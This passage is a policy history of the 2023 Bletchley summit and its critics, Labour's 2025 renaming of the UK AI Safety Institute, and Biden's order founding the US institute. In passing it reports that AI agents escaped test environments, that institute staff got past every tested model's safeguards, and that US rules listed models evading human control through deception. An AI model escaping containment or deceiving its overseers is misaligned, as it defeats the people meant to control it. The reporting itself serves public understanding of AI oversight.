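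Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and offered a precedent for the critics' concerns. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that governments had once warned in good faith of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", which never happened. Meanwhile, he argued, they paid too little attention to the flaws in ordinary software that let criminals and hostile states steal data on an industrial scale. Martin still thought the summit was a very good idea, but he worried that governments could again devote their limited effort to the wrong threat.

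Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits, then answered questions about how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

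The experiments are good evidence against the idea that talk of extinction makes the public stop caring about discrimination or misinformation. But they measured only what people say shortly after reading a few headlines, and months of news coverage may have a different effect. They also can't settle the argument about government, because they did not measure ministers' attention, summit agendas or budgets. Survey respondents can add one worry to another, but a minister who spends a morning on loss of control has less time for other issues.

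The evidence on the British government's own choices is mixed. The Taskforce's turn to safety mostly took resources from the promotion of AI, not from work on discrimination. But Computer Weekly reports that the government quietly disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in early September 2023, the month the Taskforce added "Frontier" to its name. The timing does not show that one caused the other, and closing an advisory board matters much less than cutting a budget.

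### Science fiction

A writer for ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative Party members and activists, complained that the summit had neglected practical problems and taken up "sci-fi narratives" about an AI apocalypse. The writer argued that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence, so governments should leave existential risk to philosophers and prepare for the effect on jobs. The car had destroyed the carriage industry but created far more work than it took away, the writer said, and AI might do the same if governments managed the change. The writer would have liked Sunak to use the summit to promote Britain's system of leaving AI to existing regulators.

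This criticism from the right has a lot in common with the unions' letter. The article cites an estimate that AI could put 300 million jobs at risk in Europe and the United States. It is less hostile to the summit's agenda than it sounds, because the writer accepts that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and such misuse was one of the summit's two subjects.

Donelan addressed this criticism in her foreword to the institute's founding document, where she quoted I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Turing at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." She promised that the institute would move the discussion from speculation towards evidence. The participants in Teo's session agreed with ConservativeHome that existing models posed no existential risk, but disagreed with it about what follows. If governments will have plenty of warning before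 AI becomes dangerous, they can safely wait, and the money is better spent on retraining workers, but if the warning may be short, they need people who can test for the danger before it arrives. Nobody at the time could show how much warning there would be. In 2026 the Commons committee reported that AI agents had escaped from test environments, which doesn't prove that extinction is likely but makes loss of control hard to dismiss as science fiction.

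### The companies' interests

The open letter's signatories also objected that frontier systems came from "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They feared regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. Alex Davies-Jones, a Labour technology spokesperson, had said in July that she feared "the big players dictating what the regulations should be". A contributor to *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point*, in the London financial district's newspaper City AM, warned of a "regulatory hijack" but welcomed the institute. Brooks thought the risk of a collapse in competition was getting too little attention, though he had an interest in saying so because Stability AI was a smaller rival of the companies with most influence at Bletchley.

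Martin explains how a company could gain from asking for regulation. New rules cost money to follow, and a rich company can afford that more easily than a newcomer, so the rules help protect its position. The Government Office for Science was also wary of the companies. It wrote in its paper that many of the experts who thought artificial general intelligence was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and that the need to attract investors was highly likely to influence what people in the industry told the public and the government.

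Martin's mechanism, however, is a poor description of what Sunak did. Sunak created no licence or costly rules that could keep newcomers out. Testing was voluntary, and the body that did it could not stop companies from releasing anything. If the companies captured policy in 2023, they benefited from the absence of regulation, which Sunak also defended on general free-market grounds. Many of those who warned of extinction, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were academics who did not run an AI company.

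Later appointments gave the critics new grounds for complaint. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers on taking outside jobs, considered Sunak's plan to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) notes that Sunak had met the company once as prime minister, at the round table with three chief executives in May 2023, and might have come across it at larger events. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he did in office, though it accepted that his policies might have benefited a company like Anthropic.

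Under ACOBA's conditions, Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, start any contact with it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts until July 2026, two years after he left office. Until then, he also had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister. ACOBA also barred him indefinitely from using privileged information from his time in office. Sunak said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had founded.

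Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, took a role at Anthropic in 2026. His case is closer to what the critics feared, because his job preparing the summit had included talking to frontier AI companies.

Neither appointment shows that Anthropic influenced the summit. A job in 2025 or 2026 is poor evidence of what someone wanted in 2023, and ACOBA found no sign that Sunak had acted in the hope of getting a job. But ACOBA was looking for something close to a bargain, and companies can influence policy without one. Ministers who depend on a few companies for access and expertise may come to see AI as those companies do. Sunak cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act. The appointments are consistent with his having come to share the companies' outlook in this way, and also with his having simply been right to take the warnings seriously.

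### The guest list

Kate Bell, assistant general secretary of the TUC, whose 48 member unions have 5.5 million members, said that unions had been denied proper representation at Bletchley. In a statement that Cantwell-Corn published alongside the letter, she objected to leaving the future of AI to "tech bros and politicians". According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups that had come to London for the summit met separately at the British Library. Labour politicians told PoliticsHome that the government had kept them "in the dark" about its plans, and argued for a cross-party consensus on issues affecting the future of humanity. This was an early sign that some in Labour wanted to work with the Conservatives on the subject.

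Clifford said the venue was too small for more than 100 people, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. Officials added that a focused discussion needed a small group. They said they had also consulted more widely, through a round table with civil society groups and four official events before the summit with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. Some people from outside government and industry did attend, and several, including Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, chaired sessions.

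The small venue explains why there were few guests, but not why those guests were chosen. Martin defended the summit on nearly every point but answered "of course not" to the question of whether the right people were there, and added that the necessary conversation was far too large for any one meeting.

### China

Objections to China's presence came mainly from Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him just before the summit asking him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, told PoliticsHome he could understand the wish to bring everybody together to set some rules. But he called China "a malign actor" and "a bloody threat", and thought Britain should reduce its dependence on it.

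Sunak had anticipated this in his speech, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Martin added that keeping China out of the talks would not slow its development of AI. China signed the Declaration, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable advances.

Inviting China had a drawback. CSIS observed that the talks on cyber-attacks seemed to deal only with threats from criminals and other non-state groups, while policymakers in Washington were greatly concerned about attacks by China itself. Whether the invitation was worthwhile despite this depends on which danger one has in mind. An AI system that escaped human control could harm every country, and a rule against building one would achieve little if China ignored it. A politician who sees AI mainly as a weapon for hostile states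 has much less reason to invite one of them. Truss and Duncan Smith were objecting to Sunak's judgement about China, so we can infer little from their objections about how they viewed the risk of extinction.

### Sunak's legacy

Sunak had to hold an election within fifteen months, and his party was far behind in the polls. Commentators suspected that he wanted something to be remembered for. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) wrote that leading the world's response to AI might be Sunak's best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. But Gill also thought people should take Sunak at his word, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

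The prime minister drew criticism for interviewing Elon Musk on stage on the second evening. Martin called the decision "silly". Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, found Sunak oddly deferential and noted that some people already expected him to look for work in Silicon Valley if he lost the election. Gill still judged the summit a brief success because it had produced agreements on testing, a scientific report and further summits, which was close to the most that had seemed possible two weeks earlier.

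Sunak could have both wanted a legacy and sincerely feared AI, and a politician who wanted only credit could have chosen an easier subject. A stronger criticism is that he did little to make his work last. At the Conservative conference that autumn, the backbencher Alicia Kearns had said that holding a summit without following through would be "the worst thing we can do". Sunak had promised the institute funding for the rest of the decade, but he had not asked Parliament to establish it in law.

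## June 2024 to February 2025: Labour keeps the institute and renames it

Sunak called a general election for 4 July 2024, eight months after Bletchley. No Act of Parliament protected the AI Safety Institute, so a new government could have closed it without passing a law. Labour promised to establish it permanently in law and to put legal duties on the companies whose models it tested. By the end of February 2025 Labour had kept the institute running, added a team to work on crime and changed its name, but had fulfilled neither promise.

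### Five manifestos

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The full sentence, which Computer Weekly reproduced, also promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. It did not name the danger the regulation would address, so a voter could read it as a response to talk of extinction or to much more ordinary harms. Even so, none of the other four main parties singled out frontier AI developers for legal duties.

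Lawyers at CMS, in *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024), pointed out that Labour's idea resembled a proposal Sunak's government had published in February 2024, in its response to the consultation on Donelan's white paper. In that response, ministers made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations developing highly capable general-purpose systems. They accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, but wanted to understand the risks first. Five months before the election, then, the two largest parties nearly agreed on the policy and differed mainly about when to carry it out.

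*The Conservative and Unionist Party Manifesto 2024* (2024) compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, and describes Britain as "already leading global work on AI safety". It promises continued investment of more than £1.5 billion in large computing clusters, partly for research into safe use, but does not mention the institute by name. This is surprisingly little attention for a subject on which Sunak had hosted a world summit the previous autumn. The party still supported work on AI safety but evidently did not expect it to win many votes.

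The Liberal Democrats proposed a "clear, workable and well-resourced" framework covering AI in every sector. They wanted AI to be transparent, accurate and unbiased, and would have stopped police and others from using facial recognition surveillance, which they said was most likely to misidentify black people and women. They also hoped to agree common standards with other countries for testing and auditing AI. Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) described plans to exploit and regulate AI as prominent in the party's programme. The Greens wanted a "precautionary" approach, alignment with European rules, protection for workers and a coordinated response to future risks from AI. A precautionary approach could cover loss of control, but the specific harms the Greens listed were discrimination, bias and threats to privacy. Reform UK did not mention AI.

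The political scientist Jason Tucker (2024) welcomed this variety in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, since the parties had barely mentioned AI in their 2019 manifestos. He concluded that "the earlier panic around AI seems to be subsiding". The manifestos show that no party campaigned on the risk of extinction. But they are a poor measure of how worried politicians were, because parties write manifestos to win votes and, as Tucker says, few people were going to choose a party for its AI policy.

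### A bill without a name

Labour's plans had become more modest since June 2023, when Lucy Powell wanted companies to need a licence, which the state could refuse, to build large language models. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who by then spoke for the party on technology, promised a statutory code that would require companies to share data from their own tests with the state, according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird. *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, by another law firm, Osborne Clarke, adds that Labour intended to leave in place the voluntary codes that companies had already accepted and make sure they kept to them.

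Labour won, and Kyle became technology secretary. On 17 July King Charles read out the new government's programme for Parliament. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) names planned bills, such as the Employment Rights Bill and the English Devolution Bill, but names no bill in its sentence on AI. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, which did not commit them to introducing any. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) contrasted this with the more than 35 bills elsewhere in the speech. Tech Monitor reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the plan but considered it only a first step towards wider regulation.

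Kyle was firmer nine days later in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Kyle, 2024). He said the legislation would put the institute on a statutory footing and give it "a permanent remit". The new duties would fall on a small number of developers, not on people who merely use AI, and would concern the systems "of tomorrow and not today". He promised to consult on the details "shortly".

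Someone worried about loss of control would ask for rules on future systems, since few people thought the models of 2024 could escape human control. Such rules also suit a minister who wants to avoid a quarrel with companies about the products they are selling now. Kyle justified the plan by saying it would benefit growth, public trust and business confidence. In the statement announcing it, he also commissioned a strategy for spreading AI through the economy.

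The consultation did not appear that autumn. At a *Financial Times* conference in November, Kyle said that Britain would legislate within the next year. The bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, which relays the newspaper's report, quotes his reason, that the institute would have "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". Tech Monitor reported that he would bring the bill forward in the current parliamentary session, which usually lasts about a year, but Slashdot's version refers to the current parliament, which could run until 2029.

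In December he reassured the companies that the law would set no stricter conditions on safety testing than the voluntary arrangement did, Hersey (2024) reported in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*. Such a law would still have had some value, because a company could not have withdrawn from it when its interests changed, and a new minister could not have dropped it without going back to Parliament. British ministers had no such law to invoke when the institute temporarily lost access to new American models in September 2026.

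In these statements, Kyle gave no reason for the delay. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes one real difficulty, the lack of agreement among experts on which risks were most urgent and how to test for them. At the Royal Society, Sunak had made much the same argument against legislating at all.

### The growth plan of January 2025

The strategy Kyle had commissioned came out on 13 January 2025. Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote it. In his foreword to the government's response, Starmer wrote that Labour had engaged Clifford "within days of our election". Ian Hogarth, another of Sunak's choices, still chaired the institute. Labour could easily have replaced both men, so keeping them is better evidence of agreement between the parties than anything in the manifestos.

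In *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Clifford (2025) argued that Britain should build far more computing power, push AI into public services and support British companies at the frontier. He reasoned that the country risked more by investing too little than by investing too much. If AI stalled, the new data centres and skills would still be useful, and if it advanced quickly, countries without a stake in it would have to accept others' decisions.

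Clifford treated the institute mainly as one of Britain's strengths, alongside Google DeepMind's headquarters, and called its success "a significant and growing source of international influence". He recommended that ministers support and enlarge it, including its research on testing models, the basic science of safety and society's resilience to AI. He also wanted more money for its grants to outside researchers, and suggested that it could take some of the exceptional people he wanted the government to recruit from abroad.

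Clifford did want ministers to explain quickly how they would regulate frontier models, but he said a top priority of any such regulation should be to preserve the trust and collaboration the institute had built with the companies. This concern is sensible, since the institute learned most of what it knew through access the companies gave voluntarily. But prioritising the relationship also gave the companies some influence over the law, because they could say that a duty they disliked would damage it.

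Kyle's department accepted the recommendation. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a response published the same day, officials promised to consult on legislation that would "help kickstart growth" and protect people from "critical risks" posed by the next generation of models. They wrote that the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body" and gave spring 2025 as the date for acting on the recommendation. They put off deciding the institute's funding until the next spending reviews, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Labour neither repeated nor withdrew the Sunak government's promise to fund the institute for the rest of the decade.

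Ministers restated the plan for a law twice more over the following weeks. Their reply to a report by the Commons science committee again included a plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Days before the next international summit, a minister said in a statement on cyber-security, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the government "will deliver on our manifesto commitment" through highly targeted legislation.

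### 11 February: the refusal in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February. It was the third in the series that Sunak had begun, after Bletchley and Seoul, and its organisers had dropped "Safety" from the title. About 60 countries, including France, China and India, endorsed a closing statement calling for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. The United States and Britain refused to sign. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had attacked heavy regulation of AI in his speech at the summit.

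The British government said that the Paris statement did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or deal with "harder questions" about national security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* gives the same two reasons. Britain's objection fits with concern about extreme risk, since someone who feared losing control of AI might well have found the statement disappointing.

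But both objections were to things the statement left out. The statement was not binding, so Britain could have signed it and asked for more, as governments often do. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain wrote and promoted in 2023, also had little practical detail. The stated reasons may have been sincere, but they do not explain why Britain had come to treat vagueness as a reason not to sign.

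### 14 February: the speech in Munich

Three days later, on a Friday, Kyle spoke at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The press already had the news, and MLex had published *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) at one minute past midnight.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle began with the opportunities AI offers and said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He then described harms he said were "happening right now": state-sponsored hackers were using AI to write malicious code, and criminals had stolen $25 million by impersonating bank officials on a video call. He announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, and said its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding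 what counted as bias or discrimination.

Much of the speech drew on the institute's findings. In 2024, for the first time, models had performed at PhD level on sets of questions in chemistry and biology. The institute's staff had got round the safeguards of every model they tested. Kyle, who had earlier mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of sudden progress, told them to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer had released them openly. Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

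The new criminal misuse team was to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It would study, among other subjects, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Reports of these AI-made images had quadrupled in a year, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. Earlier that month ministers had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools designed to produce them. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on scientific abilities that could have both civilian and military uses.

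Towards the end, Kyle turned to AI that acts by itself. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley and Yoshua Bengio had led, on the possibility that the models themselves, as well as people misusing them, might create risks. He said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Sunak, who had founded the institute as prime minister, had told the public not to lose sleep over the same possibility. Kyle used stronger language even though he rejected doomsayers, but he proposed no limit on development and assured his audience that testing was no "barrier to market access".

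The same day, Kyle's department announced an agreement that the government's new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated with Anthropic. The unit grew out of Clifford's plan and was meant to strengthen Britain's position in the industry. The government and Anthropic would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and the government wanted similar agreements with other companies. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* described the agreement as closer to a memorandum of understanding than a firm commitment.

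Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would also keep working with the institute on research and evaluation. Kyle's department was now looking for help from a company whose models it also tested. This gave ministers a reason to want good news from the institute's scientists, though it does not mean the scientists would go easier on Anthropic.

### What changed in the remit

Kyle explained the change to Parliament on 24 February in a written statement, which does not involve questions in the chamber, and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee. Both documents can be compared with the Sunak government's founding paper of November 2023.

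| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | A priority for testing | Kept, with closer ties to defence and cyber-security agencies |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | Cyber-crime listed, no dedicated team | New team with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed among harms to society | Excluded |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Excluded |
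| Manipulation, psychological harm, effects on democracy | Listed among harms to society | Neither excluded nor listed |
| Weak safeguards | A priority for testing | Kept |
| Loss of control | A priority for testing | Kept, in different words |

The only research Kyle clearly removed was the work on bias and discrimination. In his letter, Kyle (2025) said his department was addressing these through a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they use. Neither fully replaces the removed research. Under the 2023 plan, government scientists with privileged access were to examine the most advanced models for biased answers and reasoning, and a competition for ways to reduce bias does not give anyone that access.

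Freedom of speech is a stranger exclusion, because it had never been on the list. Kyle may have meant large-scale disinformation and trust in institutions, which the UK government had included in 2023. He may also have been answering a false accusation that the institute policed opinions.

The change gave fraud and images of child abuse a team and dropped discrimination. All three are present harms, so it was neither of the moves that critics often describe, from present harms to extreme ones or the other way round. The word "security" fits the harms that Kyle added much more naturally than it fits discrimination, because those harms come from criminals, whereas discrimination by an algorithm usually comes from an employer, a bank or a government department that is breaking no law on purpose.

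#### Loss of control

Research on loss of control continued, but the UK government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, does not mention it. The release lists weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse. Relying on this release, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the institute would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats, and Computing reported that it would focus on cyber-security and crime.

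In Munich, however, Kyle had said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He repeated Bengio's warning about risks from the models themselves in both his letter and his statement to Parliament, and in the statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he called the institute "critical" to dealing with those risks. The warning comes last in both documents, after crime and weapons.

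The first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each, and the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists "oversight and control" of highly capable systems among the fund's purposes. Although the grants were small compared with the cost of frontier AI, they are stronger evidence than a minister's closing paragraph that the government had not abandoned the subject. The institute's letter to Burnham in November 2026 shows that its staff were still working on the problem long after the change of name.

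#### Money and staff

None of Kyle's February documents includes a budget or staff number for the institute. He told an audience in Munich that Britain had "the largest team in a government" devoted to understanding AI's capabilities and risks, but that does not show whether the team was growing. The government's most recent figure for the work was the £100 million it first gave the Taskforce in 2023. Kyle announced no new money for the criminal misuse team, so the institute may have had to fund it from its existing budget. There is no sign of a deep cut, and in late 2026 the institute still had far more money than its American counterpart.

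### The reception

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had complained in 2023 that the plans for Bletchley focused too much on existential risk, was again the most prominent critic. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the government was leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed after promising to tackle them through the AI Safety Institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such cases could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

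Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that Britain meant to use frontier AI in defence. She argued that such models have security flaws and can leak the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would be used to approve systems before they were ready. On the day of the Anthropic agreement, she also called for evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

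The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, objected from the opposite direction. Ayesha Bhatti argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. She thought the new name achieved little because the institute had always focused mainly on extreme risks, such as biological weapons and cyber threats, in which other countries were losing interest.

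Most defenders of the change had a stake in the institute. Hogarth said that its focus "from the start has been on security" and presented the criminal misuse team as the next stage of the same work. Kyle said that the work "won't change", although his department's press release called the announcement a "reset" and the institute "revitalised".

The Independent, Computing and Infosecurity Magazine quote no Conservative, Liberal Democrat, Green or Reform politician on the renaming. The Conservatives had founded the institute, and the Liberal Democrats had promised the previous summer to make AI unbiased, so both had reason to comment. Politicians from these parties may have objected elsewhere, but their absence from the three reports suggests that no party saw much advantage in contesting the change. The sharpest criticism of a Labour minister came from organisations whose complaints were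 much closer to Labour's own position in 2023.

### Why "Security"?

Many observers thought that Labour was trying to please Donald Trump, who had returned to the White House on 20 January. The timing supports them, since Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration on a Tuesday and dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name that Friday. Kyle's remarks about bias and free speech also support them. American conservatives had been accusing technology companies of political bias and censorship, and Kyle made a point of saying that the institute would not work on these issues, although they were not part of its job. He also praised American companies for having "shown the lead" on security risks.

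The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa makes the fullest case for this explanation in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She reports that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to unequal outcomes. She adds that Britain and the United States later proposed renaming the international network of safety institutes, and that the other members refused.

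Some of Rachovitsa's evidence is weaker than it looks. Clifford's plan, published a week before Trump took office, already discussed "societal resilience research". The American institute kept the word "safety" in its name until June 2025, so Kyle was not copying it when he renamed the British one. Rachovitsa also says that both institutes now deal only with security risks, which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's remarks about control or with the grants. She notes, too, that Britain helped to lead the network's second and third joint testing exercises while the Americans stayed away. If ministers were deferring to Washington, they did so on vocabulary and on bias, but they kept the research on losing control of AI.

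Growth does not explain why ministers chose the word "security", although it was the reason they gave most prominently. They put growth in the title of the press release, a month after publishing Clifford's plan, and argued there that a stronger institute would raise public confidence and so get more people using AI. But Donelan had made the same argument about confidence using the word "safety" when she announced the Taskforce in April 2023, and Clifford had praised the institute under its old name. Bhatti, who cared about adoption more than almost anyone else who commented, thought neither name would help.

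Kyle and Hogarth also claimed that the new name described the work better. Kyle told Parliament that it reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and he added in his letter that it matched what the public would expect, though he cited no survey. The claim has some merit. Weapons, cyber-attacks and weak safeguards made up a large part of the 2023 plan, and Bhatti, who had no wish to help the government, agreed that the institute's main concern had always been extreme risk.

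The accuracy of the new name depends on what "security" means. In 2023 the UK government defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and disruption, and AI safety as understanding and preventing harms from AI of every kind, deliberate or accidental. By those definitions "AI Security Institute" is a bad name for a body that studies whether a model might deceive its operators, because nobody is attacking the model. Kyle was using "security" more broadly, for any serious threat to the country and its people, which can include a system that escapes control. But that broader sense would also have fitted the institute in 2023, so accuracy cannot explain why he changed the name that week.

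The documents best fit a mix of explanations. The institute's existing work made "security" a plausible name, and a government preoccupied with growth wanted to sound practical, not gloomy. The new mood in Washington probably determined the timing and the remarks about free speech. The evidence for this last point is circumstantial, because no published document records ministers discussing the American reaction.

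In February, Kyle also did not mention a statutory footing, an arm's-length body or binding duties on developers in his Munich speech, the press release, his letter to Onwurah or his statement to Parliament. His department had promised action on all three by the spring. The institute still had no Act of its own in July 2026, when Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office.

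## October 2023 to July 2025: the American institute under Biden and Trump

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers the president already has, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. The order led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. By the summer of 2025, the institute had been renamed and its list of tasks left out loss of control.

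### Biden's order

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opens with harms that most of Bletchley's critics would have recognised. In it, Biden warns that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, stifle competition and threaten national security. The opening does not mention extinction. The order then sets out eight principles, the first on safety and security and the rest on innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and leadership abroad. Two days after the order, Kamala Harris described the same policy in London when she said that AI safety should cover the full spectrum of risk.

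Loss of control appears further down in Biden's executive order, in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyber-attacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This wording was plainer than the Bletchley Declaration's vague reference to unintended issues of control, and Biden attached a legal duty to it.

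Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how they protected both from theft. They also had to share their safety test results, including any on whether a model could copy itself. Until officials set a better threshold, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters, those theoretically capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster running at that minimum speed would have taken about twelve days to train a model that crossed the general threshold.

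Biden imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The companies had to inform the government but did not need its permission to train or release anything. This was still more than Sunak had asked for, since all disclosure to the British institute was voluntary.

### A small office in a standards agency

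Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced the institute while she was in Britain for the summit. She put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), her department's agency for measurement methods and technical standards. The Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study "emerging AI risks and address known impacts". The institute would support the duties that Biden's order had given the department, but neither the order nor any Act of Congress had created it. Revoking the order would therefore not close the institute, and a commerce secretary could change it without asking Congress.

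Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, thought NIST was a good place for the institute. She told VentureBeat that NIST was nonpartisan and that its staff were federal employees, "not at the whims of whoever is in power". She also said funding was a problem, and the article described the institute as an "unfunded mandate", a task the government assigns without paying for it.

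In January 2024 four senators, including Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, tried to fix this by requesting $10 million for the institute (Nextgov, *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, 2024). The institute got up to $10 million, but NIST had to find it within its existing research programme, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million (Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2024). NIST's whole budget fell by over 10 per cent, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. In May NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee that the agency had frozen hiring (Taylor, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, 2024). Biden asked for another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work the following year and did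 not get it.

Raimondo's appointments suggest more concern about extreme risk than the order's opening paragraph does. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became director, and Elham Tabassi of NIST became chief technology officer. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* then announced Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, and in 2023 he had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. Rob Reich, a Stanford philosopher who works on technology and democracy, joined as a senior adviser.

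On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, so that its staff could test them and suggest improvements with their British colleagues. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies. The agreements were voluntary, so they would not end simply because Trump revoked the order.

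### Three Republican objections

Ted Cruz of Texas was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, and he became the institute's most persistent critic. He and his party made three complaints, usually together. They thought Biden was regulating too much and writing left-wing ideas into AI, and some of them thought the talk of extinction was nonsense.

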